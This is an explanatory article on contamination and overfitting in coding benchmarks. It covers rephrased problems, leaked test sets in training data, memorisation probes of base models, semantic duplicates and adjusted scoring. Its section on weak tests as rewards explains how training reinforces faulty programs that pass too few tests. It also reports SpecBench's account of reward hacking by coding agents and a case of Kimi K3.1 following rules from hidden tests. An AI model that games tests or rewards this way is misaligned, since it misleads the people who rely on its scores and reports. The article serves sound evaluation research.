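If a model has adapted to a benchmark's phrasing, rewording the problems should lower its score. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems in seven ways. They ran 51 models with greedy decoding on the resulting 828 problems, called EvoEval.

GPT-4 wrote each altered problem along with a solution and tests, then solved the problem again from its description. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 rephrased the description and repeated the process. The researchers then checked every problem by hand.

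| Version | Problems | What changed | Average change from HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 100 | Extra or less common requirements | −58.7% |
| Creative | 100 | A new problem told as an unusual story | −50.2% |
| Subtle | 100 | One small change to a requirement | −5.0% |
| Combine | 100 | Two problems merged into one | −78.1% |
| Tool Use | 100 | A new problem with ready-made helper functions | −4.9% |
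| Verbose | 164 | Longer wording, same task | −3.4% for instruction-tuned models, +0.5% for base models |
| Concise | 164 | Shorter wording, same task | −4.0% for instruction-tuned models, +2.1% for base models |

The changes are relative, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%. Xia and colleagues emphasise the average fall of 39.4% over the first five versions and describe it as a sign of possible overfitting. Most of that fall comes from the Difficult, Creative and Combine problems. GPT-4 had instructions to make the Difficult problems harder, and merging two problems makes a harder one. A model with no special familiarity with HumanEval would score lower on these too.

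Subtle is more informative. One HumanEval problem asks for the number of vowels in a string, and its Subtle version asks for lowercase vowels only. The new problem is about as hard as the old one, but a model that repeats the original solution will get it wrong. Instruction-tuned models scored an average of 7.6% lower on Subtle than on HumanEval, while base models scored less than 1% lower. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction-tuned models may have memorised the benchmark.

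The contrast looks weaker with a fairer baseline. Subtle uses only 100 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and models do better on the original versions of those 100 than on the full benchmark. Measured against the same 100 problems, models lost 24.0% on average instead of 5.0%. They therefore kept 76% of their score instead of 95%, or 0.8 times as much. The figures for the two kinds of model appear to use the full benchmark, since they average about 5%. If the same factor applies to both kinds, instruction-tuned models lost about 26% and base models about 21%, so base models probably struggled with the subtle changes too.

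The table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the pairs vary a great deal. On Subtle, one problem is worth one point.

| Model | Version | HumanEval | Subtle | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | Base | 45.1% | 47.0% | +1.9 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 74.4% | 61.0% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | Base | 50.6% | 47.0% | −3.6 |
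| | Instruction-tuned | 78.0% | 67.0% | −11.0 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | Base | 52.4% | 47.0% | −5.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 51.8% | 43.0% | −8.8 |
| CodeLlama, 70 billion | Base | 60.4% | 49.0% | −11.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 65.0% | −1.5 |

Both DeepSeek-Coder pairs fit the average pattern, with a wide gap, but the largest CodeLlama pair shows the opposite. Instruction tuning therefore does not necessarily make models fragile, and the fragility of the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder models may come from the particular data that DeepSeek used.

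Verbose and Concise provide a cleaner comparison because they keep all 164 problems and the same tests, so harder requirements can't explain a drop in scores. A rewording that left out something important could, but it should also hurt base models, whose scores rose slightly. The drop is too small to be significant for any single model, since a 3.4% loss is only about four problems for a model that solves 120. The evidence is instead that almost all the instruction-tuned models scored lower. However, base models continued the signature and docstring directly, while instruction-tuned models received them in their developers' recommended request format, so wording and prompt format may both have contributed.

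Results on the Tool Use problems suggest that the form of training data affects scores. Each problem supplies finished helper functions that the model can use in its answer. Base models scored 122.0% higher with the helpers than on the same problems without them, while instruction-tuned models scored only 60.4% higher. Xia and colleagues point out that instruction data mostly consists of self-contained functions, which don't train models to use existing ones. Part of the gap arises because the instruction-tuned models scored higher without helpers, so the same gain in points is a smaller percentage for them. But this doesn't explain why some base models overtook their instruction-tuned versions once the helpers were available.

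A rewritten benchmark can favour particular training data too. WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2 have similar HumanEval scores (73.8% and 70.7%), but WizardCoder solved 48 of the 100 Difficult problems and Phind solved 22. On the Combine problems, Phind was ahead by 25 to 20. WizardCoder's training exercises came from Evol-Instruct, and GPT-4 created the Difficult problems in much the same way, by making existing ones harder. WizardCoder may have done better on the Difficult problems because it is better at hard problems, or because its training exercises resembled them.

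EvoEval covers only HumanEval, but MBUPP does something comparable for MBPP, with rewritten descriptions and several accepted sets of tests for a problem. The alternative sets matter because a one-sentence description often allows more than one correct form of answer. If a problem asks for the smallest and largest numbers in a list, one program might return `(1, 9)` and another `[1, 9]`. Python treats these as unequal, so a single set of tests would fail one of them. A model that has learned MBPP's conventions would produce the expected form more often, and accepting both forms removes that advantage.

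### Weak tests as a reward

Tests can shape a model directly when training uses them to assign rewards. Dou and colleagues gave a program +1 if it passed all of a problem's tests, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it wasn't valid code. Their training set, APPS+, has about three tests per problem, as MBPP does, so a faulty program that passes them all earns the same reward as a correct one.

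Suppose a training problem asks for the largest number in a list, and its tests use the lists `[1, 5, 3]`, `[2, 9]` and `[4]`. A common mistake is to start with 0 and replace it whenever a larger number appears. This works on all three lists but returns 0 instead of −1 for `[-3, -1]`. Suppose also that a model trained with GRPO, the method in the reward experiment, writes a group of eight programs for this problem. Two are correct, three start from 0 and three crash on every input. The table shows each program's value relative to the group.

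| Program | Three tests, all must pass | With `[-3, -1]` added, all must pass | With `[-3, -1]` added, reward is the share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.11 |
| Starts from 0 (3) | +0.77 | −0.58 | +0.52 |
| Crashes (3) | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.26 |

With three tests, training reinforces each faulty program as strongly as each correct one. The group contains more faulty programs, so the mistake gets more reinforcement in total (3 × 0.77 against 2 × 0.77). Adding a fourth test that catches the mistake reverses this if a program must pass every test to be rewarded. If the reward is the share of tests passed, as in Ouyang and colleagues' execution reward, the faulty program still gets 0.75, which is above the group's average of 0.53. Training then discourages the mistake only once the model's other programs improve enough to raise the average above 0.75.

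The penalty that Dou and colleagues used for drifting from the original model makes it possible to work out where such training leads. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training gives each program a new probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward/β).

The second factor depends only on the reward, so the ratio between the probabilities of two programs with equal rewards does not change. In the example, correct programs start at 25% and faulty programs that pass the three tests start at 37.5%. If the crashing programs disappear, these shares become 40% and 60%. The chance of passing the tests rises from 62.5% to 100% while the chance of being correct rises from 25% to 40%, so the gap between them grows from 37.5 to 60 percentage points.

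Weak tests can therefore widen the gap between a benchmark's base and plus scores even when both rise. Without the penalty, when two programs earn the same reward, the model tends to write the more common one even more often, and it can use the correct method less often. The effect on a benchmark is less direct because the rewards apply to training problems. The model has to repeat the habit on benchmark problems, for example by also starting from 0 in an MBPP task.

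The execution reward's effect on Qwen2.5-Coder loosely fits this account. Before training, 86% of the model's MBPP passes also passed MBPP+. At that rate, ten more MBPP passes would have added about nine on MBPP+, but the actual gain was four. The shortfall is small enough to be chance. It could also arise because newly solved tasks are probably harder for the model than those it could already solve. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with three tests per problem and the other with hundreds, and compare their base and plus scores.

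Tests can also leave part of a program unexecuted. Dou and colleagues give an example in which a test runs only 75% of a reference solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward or penalize the other 25% just as much as the code that ran. StepCoder excludes unexecuted code from the training update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages mistakes there. Removing this feature lowered its APPS+ score slightly, from 36.1% to 35.5%. The feature wouldn't help with the program that starts from 0, because the tests run the faulty line.

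Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to encourage. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that it arises naturally in agents that write more code than a person can review, because the tests become the only check. Their benchmark gives an agent a description and visible tests that exercise each feature separately. Hidden tests then use the features together, as a real user would. The visible and hidden tests resemble base and added tests, except that the hidden tests check combinations of features, while HumanEval+ mainly checks unusual inputs.

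### Small changes to familiar tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the idea behind EvoEval's Subtle problems to coding agents. It starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks drawn from 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on them. DeepSWE's grading programs check what the code does and don't require a particular implementation.

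Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase file names. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models on their own machines, allowing four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
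| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the falls. If the scores were independent and came from one attempt per task, the falls would be 2.5 and 1.9 standard errors. The actual standard errors are smaller, because the tasks come in matched pairs and each score averages several attempts.

Qin and colleagues conclude that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks, but the modified tasks may simply be harder. An extra requirement adds another way to fail, even for a model that was never trained on anything like DeepSWE. Mistakes in the updated tests would also lower every model's score.

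Kimi kept 81% of its original score and DeepSeek kept 82%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, and both figures would result if any competent agent could handle such changes about four times in five. Equal overfitting in the two models would also produce these figures, so the size of the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by making similar changes to newly written tasks. If scores on those tasks fell by only five points, most of the 13 to 16 points lost on DeepSWE would come from familiarity.

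Running the failed programs on the original tests would show how many of them solve the original task. If the modified task is too hard for a model, its programs should fail in various ways, but if the model is repeating a familiar solution, they should often pass the original tests. The same check would work on EvoEval's vowel problem, where a program that still counts capital letters passes the old tests and fails the new ones.

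Qin and colleagues cite a report in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a rule from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, after the researchers had edited the task to contradict that rule. Greater difficulty doesn't explain why a model would follow a rule that was never in its instructions. Leaked tests are a more likely cause than practice on similar tasks.

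## Test problems copied into training data

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because solutions to existing problems were already on GitHub. More than ten public repositories, for example, had solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. After OpenAI published the HumanEval problems in 2021, anyone could copy them into a public repository, and companies could then collect the copies as training data. Test problems can also enter training data through synthetic exercises or records of how people use a model.

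### Copies on the web

Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval prompt. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, a sign that people had copied the whole benchmark.

Developers often filter test problems out of their training data, but most filters look for shared runs of words, which suits ordinary text better than code. Renaming a variable changes a program's text without changing what it does. In an instruction, changing one word can change the task, as in Matton and colleagues' example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb". A filter that requires a close match therefore misses altered copies, while one that accepts a looser match removes unrelated problems.

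Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, tested whether models score higher on problems that have more copies on the web. They used problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. Both sites had released problems for years before and after September 2021, when the main training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ended. Among problems released before that date, the models did better on those mentioned more often on GitHub, even after allowing for difficulty. This association disappeared among later problems, although it should have continued if popular problems were simply easier.

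### Copies in synthetic data and usage records

Evol-Instruct, the set of rewritten exercises in Lv and colleagues' comparison, seems to contain some HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues looked up the most similar exercise for each problem in a random sample from HumanEval.

| HumanEval problem | Closest exercise in Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|
| `longest(strings)`: return the longest string in a list | The same function with a reworded description and nearly the same examples |
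| `make_a_pile(n)`: count the stones in each level of a pile | `make_a_pile(n, pattern)`, the same task with an extra input |
| `x_or_y(n, x, y)`: return x if n is prime, otherwise y | The same function and examples, reworded and moved to C++ |

Two people are unlikely to choose the name `x_or_y` and the example inputs 7, 34 and 12 independently, so these exercises are probably rewritten HumanEval problems. The closest matches for MBPP are weaker evidence of copying. For example, one MBPP task and one Evol-Instruct exercise both involve finding the perimeter of a square, but anyone might think of that problem. Matton and colleagues point out that the number of short, self-contained problems is limited, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any.

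With Evol-Instruct added to its training, Cohere's Command R model scored 9% higher on HumanEval, 2% higher on MBPP, and the same on a new set of problems. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would practice on HumanEval's format. Leakage could also help explain why Evol-Instruct beat OSS-Instruct only on HumanEval in Lv and colleagues' comparison, though that lead was small enough to be due to chance.

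Test problems can also reach training data by a less obvious route, through usage records. People who evaluate a commercial model send the benchmark's problems to the company that runs it. If the company later has annotators write good answers to a sample of real requests, the next model's training data can include test problems, sometimes paraphrased.

As evidence, Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model the beginnings of HumanEval descriptions and asked it to continue them. Given only that a function checks whether a string is happy, the model supplied HumanEval's definition, a string of at least three letters in which every three consecutive letters are distinct. In another case, it correctly continued that a function counts uppercase vowels but left out that they must be at even positions. The definition of a happy string is arbitrary, so it was almost certainly in the model's training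 data. Copies of HumanEval on the web would explain this as well as usage records do.

### Searching public training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it directly for leaked solutions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the GitHub part of the Pile, a general text collection, and the Python part of the Stack, a collection of openly licensed code. They compared each reference solution with every stretch of text of the same length and scored the similarity by how many characters would have to change. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' programs that ignores names and layout. They used the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as seen if it scored 100.

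| Solutions seen | HumanEval (of 164) | MBPP (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| In the Pile | 20 (12.2%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| In the Stack | 31 (18.9%) | 104 (20.8%) |
| In both | 16 | 2 |

These figures include matches that aren't leaks. The Pile dates from 2020, before either benchmark appeared, so its matches must be older programs that happen to be the same or nearly the same. Most of the HumanEval solutions found in the Pile are also in the Stack, which suggests that they are common pieces of code. MBPP's matches in the Stack are more likely to be real copies, because almost none of them are in the Pile. The Stack's developers had removed text that matched either benchmark, but such a filter misses altered copies.

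Some matches are false. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a program in the Stack that counts values of zero or below, because its structure is the same as that of the MBPP solution.

Models did much better on problems whose solutions they had seen in training. StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters), which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the seen MBPP problems and 33.8% of the others. On HumanEval, the figures were 64.5% and 22.6%.

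Problems whose solutions appear in training data might be easier than the rest. Riddell and colleagues checked this for MBPP with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contains only 2 of the 104 MBPP solutions found in the Stack. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of those 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the 104 were harder than average for a model trained on almost none of their solutions. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because the Pile and the Stack contain mostly the same HumanEval solutions.

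Excluding the problems seen in training lowers StarCoderBase's score from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval. If exposure explains both drops, it raised each score by about eight points, so comparing the two benchmarks would not have revealed it.

StarCoderBase failed some MBPP problems even though their solutions appear ten or more times in the Stack. One of them asks for the closest whole number smaller than n, and the solution is just `N - 1`. Riddell and colleagues suggest that a program this simple is hard to connect with any particular description. A leaked question with its solution attached should be more useful to a model than the solution alone.

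### Letting a model write past its answer

Most models' training data is secret, but a model's output can reveal some of it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin and colleagues tested four base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

Normally, the prompt for a base model contains a few solved problems and one unsolved problem, and the evaluation script cuts the output off after the answer. Qin and colleagues removed the cut-off, so the model kept writing and solving more problems in the same format until it reached a length limit. The researchers compared these additional problems with the rest of the test set, leaving out any that were in the prompt.

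Under the main rule for a match, the model has to reproduce the whole signature, docstring and reference solution for a HumanEval problem, or the description, tests and reference solution for an MBPP problem. Only capitalization and spacing may differ, so a correct program with one renamed variable doesn't count.

When ERNIE received HumanEval's problem 66, it wrote an answer and then reproduced problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. Its copy of problem 67 included the original's misspelling "examble". MiMo also reproduced problem 67 with that misspelling.

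The table shows the share of each test set that the models reproduced under this rule and under a looser one that requires only the signature and docstring (for MBPP, only the description).

| Model | What had to match | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Question and solution | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| | Question only | 98.2% | 98.8% | 25.4% | 44.7% |
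| MiMo | Question and solution | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| | Question only | 78.0% | 72.0% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek | Question and solution | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | Question only | 22.0% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Hy3 | Question and solution | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Question only | 18.9% | 17.7% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

A model can't plausibly reproduce long docstrings word for word by chance. Even DeepSeek and Hy3, which appear less contaminated, reproduced about a fifth of HumanEval's questions, as one might expect given how many copies are on GitHub. All four models reproduced more of HumanEval than of MBPP.

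### Why HumanEval+ looks clean

Under Qin and colleagues' strict rule, ERNIE's rate drops from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, although the problems are the same. The difference comes from the reference solutions, which Liu and colleagues rewrote for HumanEval+. The rule compares the output with each benchmark's own version. ERNIE reproduced 162 HumanEval+ questions but the new solution for only 10 of them. If it wrote HumanEval's original solutions after the other 152, the strict rule would not count them. Comparing its output with the original solutions would show whether it did.

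A low strict rate on HumanEval+ therefore means only that the model hasn't memorised EvalPlus's solutions. The problems are as familiar to the model as they were in HumanEval, and a memorised original solution still passes HumanEval+ unless it is one of the few with a defect.

Something similar probably happened with MBPP+. ERNIE reproduced the description and tests of 70 MBPP tasks, and the reference solution for 46 of them. It reproduced the description and tests of 134 MBPP+ tasks, but the reference solution for only 28, a much smaller share. EvalPlus corrected some of MBPP's solutions, so ERNIE may have reproduced the original versions.

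### A shorter search for MBPP

The HumanEval and MBPP rates are not directly comparable, because Qin and colleagues searched HumanEval more thoroughly. The limits below are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time.

| Benchmark | Outputs per prompt | Length limit of each output |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 4 | 1,024 tokens |
| MBPP | 1 | 256 tokens |
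| MBPP+ | 1 | 1,024 tokens |

A model could write 16 times as much text per problem in the prompt in the HumanEval search as in the MBPP search. An MBPP task with its tests and solution can easily take 150 tokens or more, so after the model's answer there was often room for at most one other task.

In the longer MBPP+ search, ERNIE reproduced 169 of the 378 descriptions, compared with only 127 of the 500 in the MBPP search. MBPP+ took its tasks from MBPP, so ERNIE's rates for MBPP are probably too low. The other models reproduced few descriptions even in the longer search, so their MBPP leakage may really be small.

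### The raw scores

Qin and colleagues measured the scores in separate runs with the cut-off in place. They tried several prompt templates for each benchmark and kept the best result. They averaged the HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores over four programs per problem and used one program per problem for MBPP and MBPP+.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 100.0% | 84.8% | 92.6% | 81.8% |
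| MiMo | 98.8% | 84.6% | 77.4% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Hy3 | 88.7% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |

MiMo solved ten more tasks than Hy3 on MBPP and ten fewer on MBPP+, so the two are about equally good on those tasks. On HumanEval, where MiMo reproduced far more of the test set, it leads by 10 points, and on HumanEval+ it leads by 7. With MBPP as the control, a rough estimate is that leakage added 10 points to MiMo's HumanEval score, though real differences between the models could account for part of that. The lead on HumanEval+ also shows that stricter tests may give little protection against leaked problems.

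ERNIE's MBPP score is suspicious too. ERNIE solved 76 more tasks than MiMo, but the strict search found only 46 leaked tasks. A model that has memorized the expected solutions can pass even MBPP's vague and faulty tasks, which may be how ERNIE, a base model, beat the best single-model score in *The Capability Frontier*, 86.2%. ERNIE may also simply be stronger than the other three models.

Baidu's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), describes the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods. The model has 280 billion parameters and has only been pretrained. It would make a poor baseline on HumanEval because it already scores 100%. No training method can raise that score, and any training that disturbs the memorised solutions will lower it. If the same training improved the model's programming, its MBPP score could rise while its HumanEval score fell.

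In the reward experiment, 10 of the 20 trained models changed in that way. Qin and colleagues did not test any of the models Ouyang and colleagues used, so it is unknown whether leakage contributed to those changes.

### Does ERNIE recite HumanEval's mistakes?

ERNIE solved every problem on HumanEval and the equivalent of 139 on HumanEval+, a loss of 25. One possible reason is that it reproduces HumanEval's original solutions, including the defective ones. This is an inference from the published figures, which can limit how large this effect could be but can't confirm that it occurred.

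A model that recited every original solution perfectly would lose 17 problems by Farrag's count of the defective solutions, or up to 21 if the four that the audit could not assess also fail. At least four of ERNIE's 25 lost problems must therefore have another cause, such as an error in a program that the model generated rather than recited.

Ordinary mistakes could also explain ERNIE's entire loss, so its size is little evidence of recitation. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of GPT-4's passes were false, and at that rate 23 of ERNIE's 164 HumanEval passes would be false. Hy3, which had little detected leakage, lost 18 problems between the two benchmarks.

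Examining ERNIE's programs would give a clearer answer. If its program for problem 124, the date check, contains the same faulty condition as HumanEval's original solution, the program probably came from memory. If ERNIE handles the date correctly but fails other problems, recitation is a poor explanation for the loss. Repeating this comparison for all the defective original solutions would show how much of the loss they cause.

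### Scores without credit for leaked problems

Qin and colleagues propose an adjusted score, which they call the Anti-Hack score. It marks every reproduced problem as failed and leaves the number of problems unchanged:

adjusted score = (credit earned on problems that the model did not reproduce) / (number of all problems).

ERNIE reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems under the strict rule. It solved the remaining six, so its adjusted score is 6/164, or 3.7%.

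| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 3.7% | 78.7% | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| MiMo | 25.8% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek | 67.8% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| Hy3 | 82.6% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 74.9% |

Across all 20 benchmarks in the study, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first place to last. This is a good reason to distrust ERNIE's lead, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

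The adjustment removes credit for every leaked problem, including those the model could have solved unaided. A model that had memorised all of HumanEval would therefore score zero, however well it could program. The adjustment lowers MiMo's HumanEval score by 73 points, whereas the comparison with Hy3 suggests that leakage raised it by about 10.

The strict rule also gives three of the four models a higher adjusted score on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, which is absurd because HumanEval+ has the same problems and stricter tests. ERNIE's score is more than twenty times as high on HumanEval+. The rule removes credit for ERNIE's memorised programs on HumanEval, but mostly not on HumanEval+, because they don't match the rewritten solutions there. When only the question has to match, ERNIE's adjusted scores are 1.8% on HumanEval and 1.2% on HumanEval+, which are at least consistent.

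An alternative is to exclude the reproduced problems from the total as well and score the model on the rest. The table shows the result for ERNIE, where a problem counts as reproduced if its description matched.

| Benchmark | Solved among reproduced tasks | Solved among the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 118 of 127 (93%) | 345 of 373 (92%) |
| MBPP+ | 134 of 169 (79%) | 175 of 209 (84%) |

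StarCoderBase did about twice as well on seen MBPP problems as on unseen ones, but ERNIE showed no such advantage. ERNIE may have been able to solve most of the tasks without memorising them, or it may have memorised many of the other tasks too and the search missed them. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the two groups of tasks using a model trained on neither, as Riddell and colleagues did with CodeGen-NL.

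### When a search finds nothing

Qin and colleagues warn that finding no match doesn't prove the training data was clean. Their method works only if the model writes out a question word for word, without being asked, before it reaches the length limit. A model can train on a problem and never do this.

The search would miss other kinds of leakage. The Stack contains solutions to MBPP problems without MBPP's descriptions, so a model trained on it may have no description to reproduce. Evol-Instruct's version of `x_or_y` has new wording and a different programming language, so a model that reproduced it exactly would not match HumanEval.

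A clean result for a base model also doesn't show whether test material leaked into its later training. Qin and colleagues looked for leakage at that stage using Terminal-Bench, whose hidden tests agents are not supposed to see. They asked the agent model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received for each of 66 tasks. An automatic judge found that the list included a rule that appears only in the hidden tests in 34 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no limits for the voices, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

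## Training problems equivalent to test problems

A semantic duplicate of a test problem is worded differently but solved by the same idea. Training on one can prepare a model for the test problem even when the function name and code are different. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning `[1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a different program for the same task in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

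| | MBPP's reference solution | Program in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Keeps a pile of lists still to unpack and takes items from the end | Goes through the items in order and calls itself on each inner list |
| Typical line | `c_num = stack.pop()` | `flattened_list.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))` |
| Last step | Reverses the result, which it collected backwards | Returns the result as it is |

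The usual filters look for shared runs of words, so they would miss this pair because the two programs share almost none. The task's description, "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure," is ten words long, so a filter that requires 13 matching words could not flag even an exact copy of the description alone. A filter that requires three matching words would flag it, but it would also flag every other exercise that begins "Write a function".

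### Rephrased HumanEval problems

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to show, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, that training on reworded test problems can greatly inflate a score. They used a language model to rephrase HumanEval's problems in Python, changing names, style and implementation, and to translate them into five other programming languages. They trained two sizes of CodeLlama on the rephrased and translated problems.

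| Training data | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval rephrased in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

After training on rephrased problems, the larger model solved 133 of the 164 problems, up from 59, and overtook GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues list at 67.0%. Even training on the C programs added 12 to 13 points, although HumanEval only accepts Python. However, the training data covered the whole test set, which is much more than a model would normally see. Yang and colleagues also didn't score the models on a second coding benchmark, so some of the gain could be real improvement in programming.

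A filter that flags ten matching words in a row detected none of the rephrased problems, partly because the rephrasing procedure rephrased a problem again whenever a filter still flagged it. Yang and colleagues' detector finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any is a rephrased version. On the rephrased and translated problems, it scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

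The detector found versions of 13 HumanEval problems in Evol-Instruct, a real training set, and 21 in another, CodeAlpaca, which contains 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. One CodeAlpaca exercise is to add the numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval problem. The model could have written this exercise without copying HumanEval.

MBPP's problems are especially likely to have equivalents in training data. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder benchmark, found many of them on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks. The crowdworkers who wrote MBPP could consult the internet, so a benchmark problem and a training example may come from the same older exercise.

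### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched 1% of the data from pretraining and all the data from later fine-tuning, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. A language model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

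similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. For each MBPP problem, Spiesberger and colleagues gave its closest matches to a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which decided whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the matches that the judge had accepted.

To measure the judge's errors, they labelled MBPP pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. The table covers 20 pairs of each kind.

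| Relationship, according to the researchers | Is it a duplicate? | How often the judge called it one |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in different words | Yes | 96.5% |
| Training program includes a solution to the test problem | Yes | 83.5% |
| Training program solves only part of the test problem | No | 5.5% |
| Unrelated | No | 4.5% |

The judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported, so Spiesberger and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. This is reasonable for the share of matches that are duplicates, but not for the share of problems with at least one duplicate. With a 4.5% false-positive rate and independent errors, a judge that checked 100 unrelated texts for a problem would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one as a duplicate.

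Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for every MBPP problem among its 100 closest matches. False alarms that the second check missed could be enough to explain that result. Two other figures are harder to explain that way. For 90% of the problems, the single closest match was already a duplicate. When they drew 100 texts at random from the closest 0.1% for each problem, about 40 were duplicates on average, many more than a 5% error rate would produce.

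The term covers a wide range of relationships, as their breakdown of 1,200 MBPP duplicates shows.

| Relationship to the MBPP problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem | 42.9% |
| More general problem | 22.6% |
| Reworded problem | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another programming language | 7.9% |
| Opposite problem, solved by the same logic | 4.1% |
| Nearly word for word | 2.2% |
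| Same problem in another human language | 1.0% |

Only 30.4% of the duplicates restate the same problem. Others require more reasoning from the model. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any contiguous sublist of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but recognizing this is a large part of the MBPP task.

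A duplicate doesn't always contain a correct solution either. The match for an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere is a C function whose formula begins with `(4/3)`. C rounds this division down to 1, so the function returns a volume that is a quarter too small.

### Filters in current use

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed how the developers of nine model releases had cleaned their training data. Every method the developers named compared text. Gemini 2.5's developers also mentioned comparing meaning but gave no details.

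Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes removing text that matched any part of any benchmark in its evaluation suite. The team focused on midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, because models seem to memorise most near the end of training. The list-flattening program in the first table comes from Dolmino, the midtraining data, so the filter did not remove it.

Checks for test problems in the training data of newer models still depend on matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searches for runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that a paraphrased or translated benchmark item "will not be found". *TRACER* (2026) instead rewrites task descriptions in a standard form before comparing them. In its example, a HumanEval docstring about matching brackets becomes one plain sentence.

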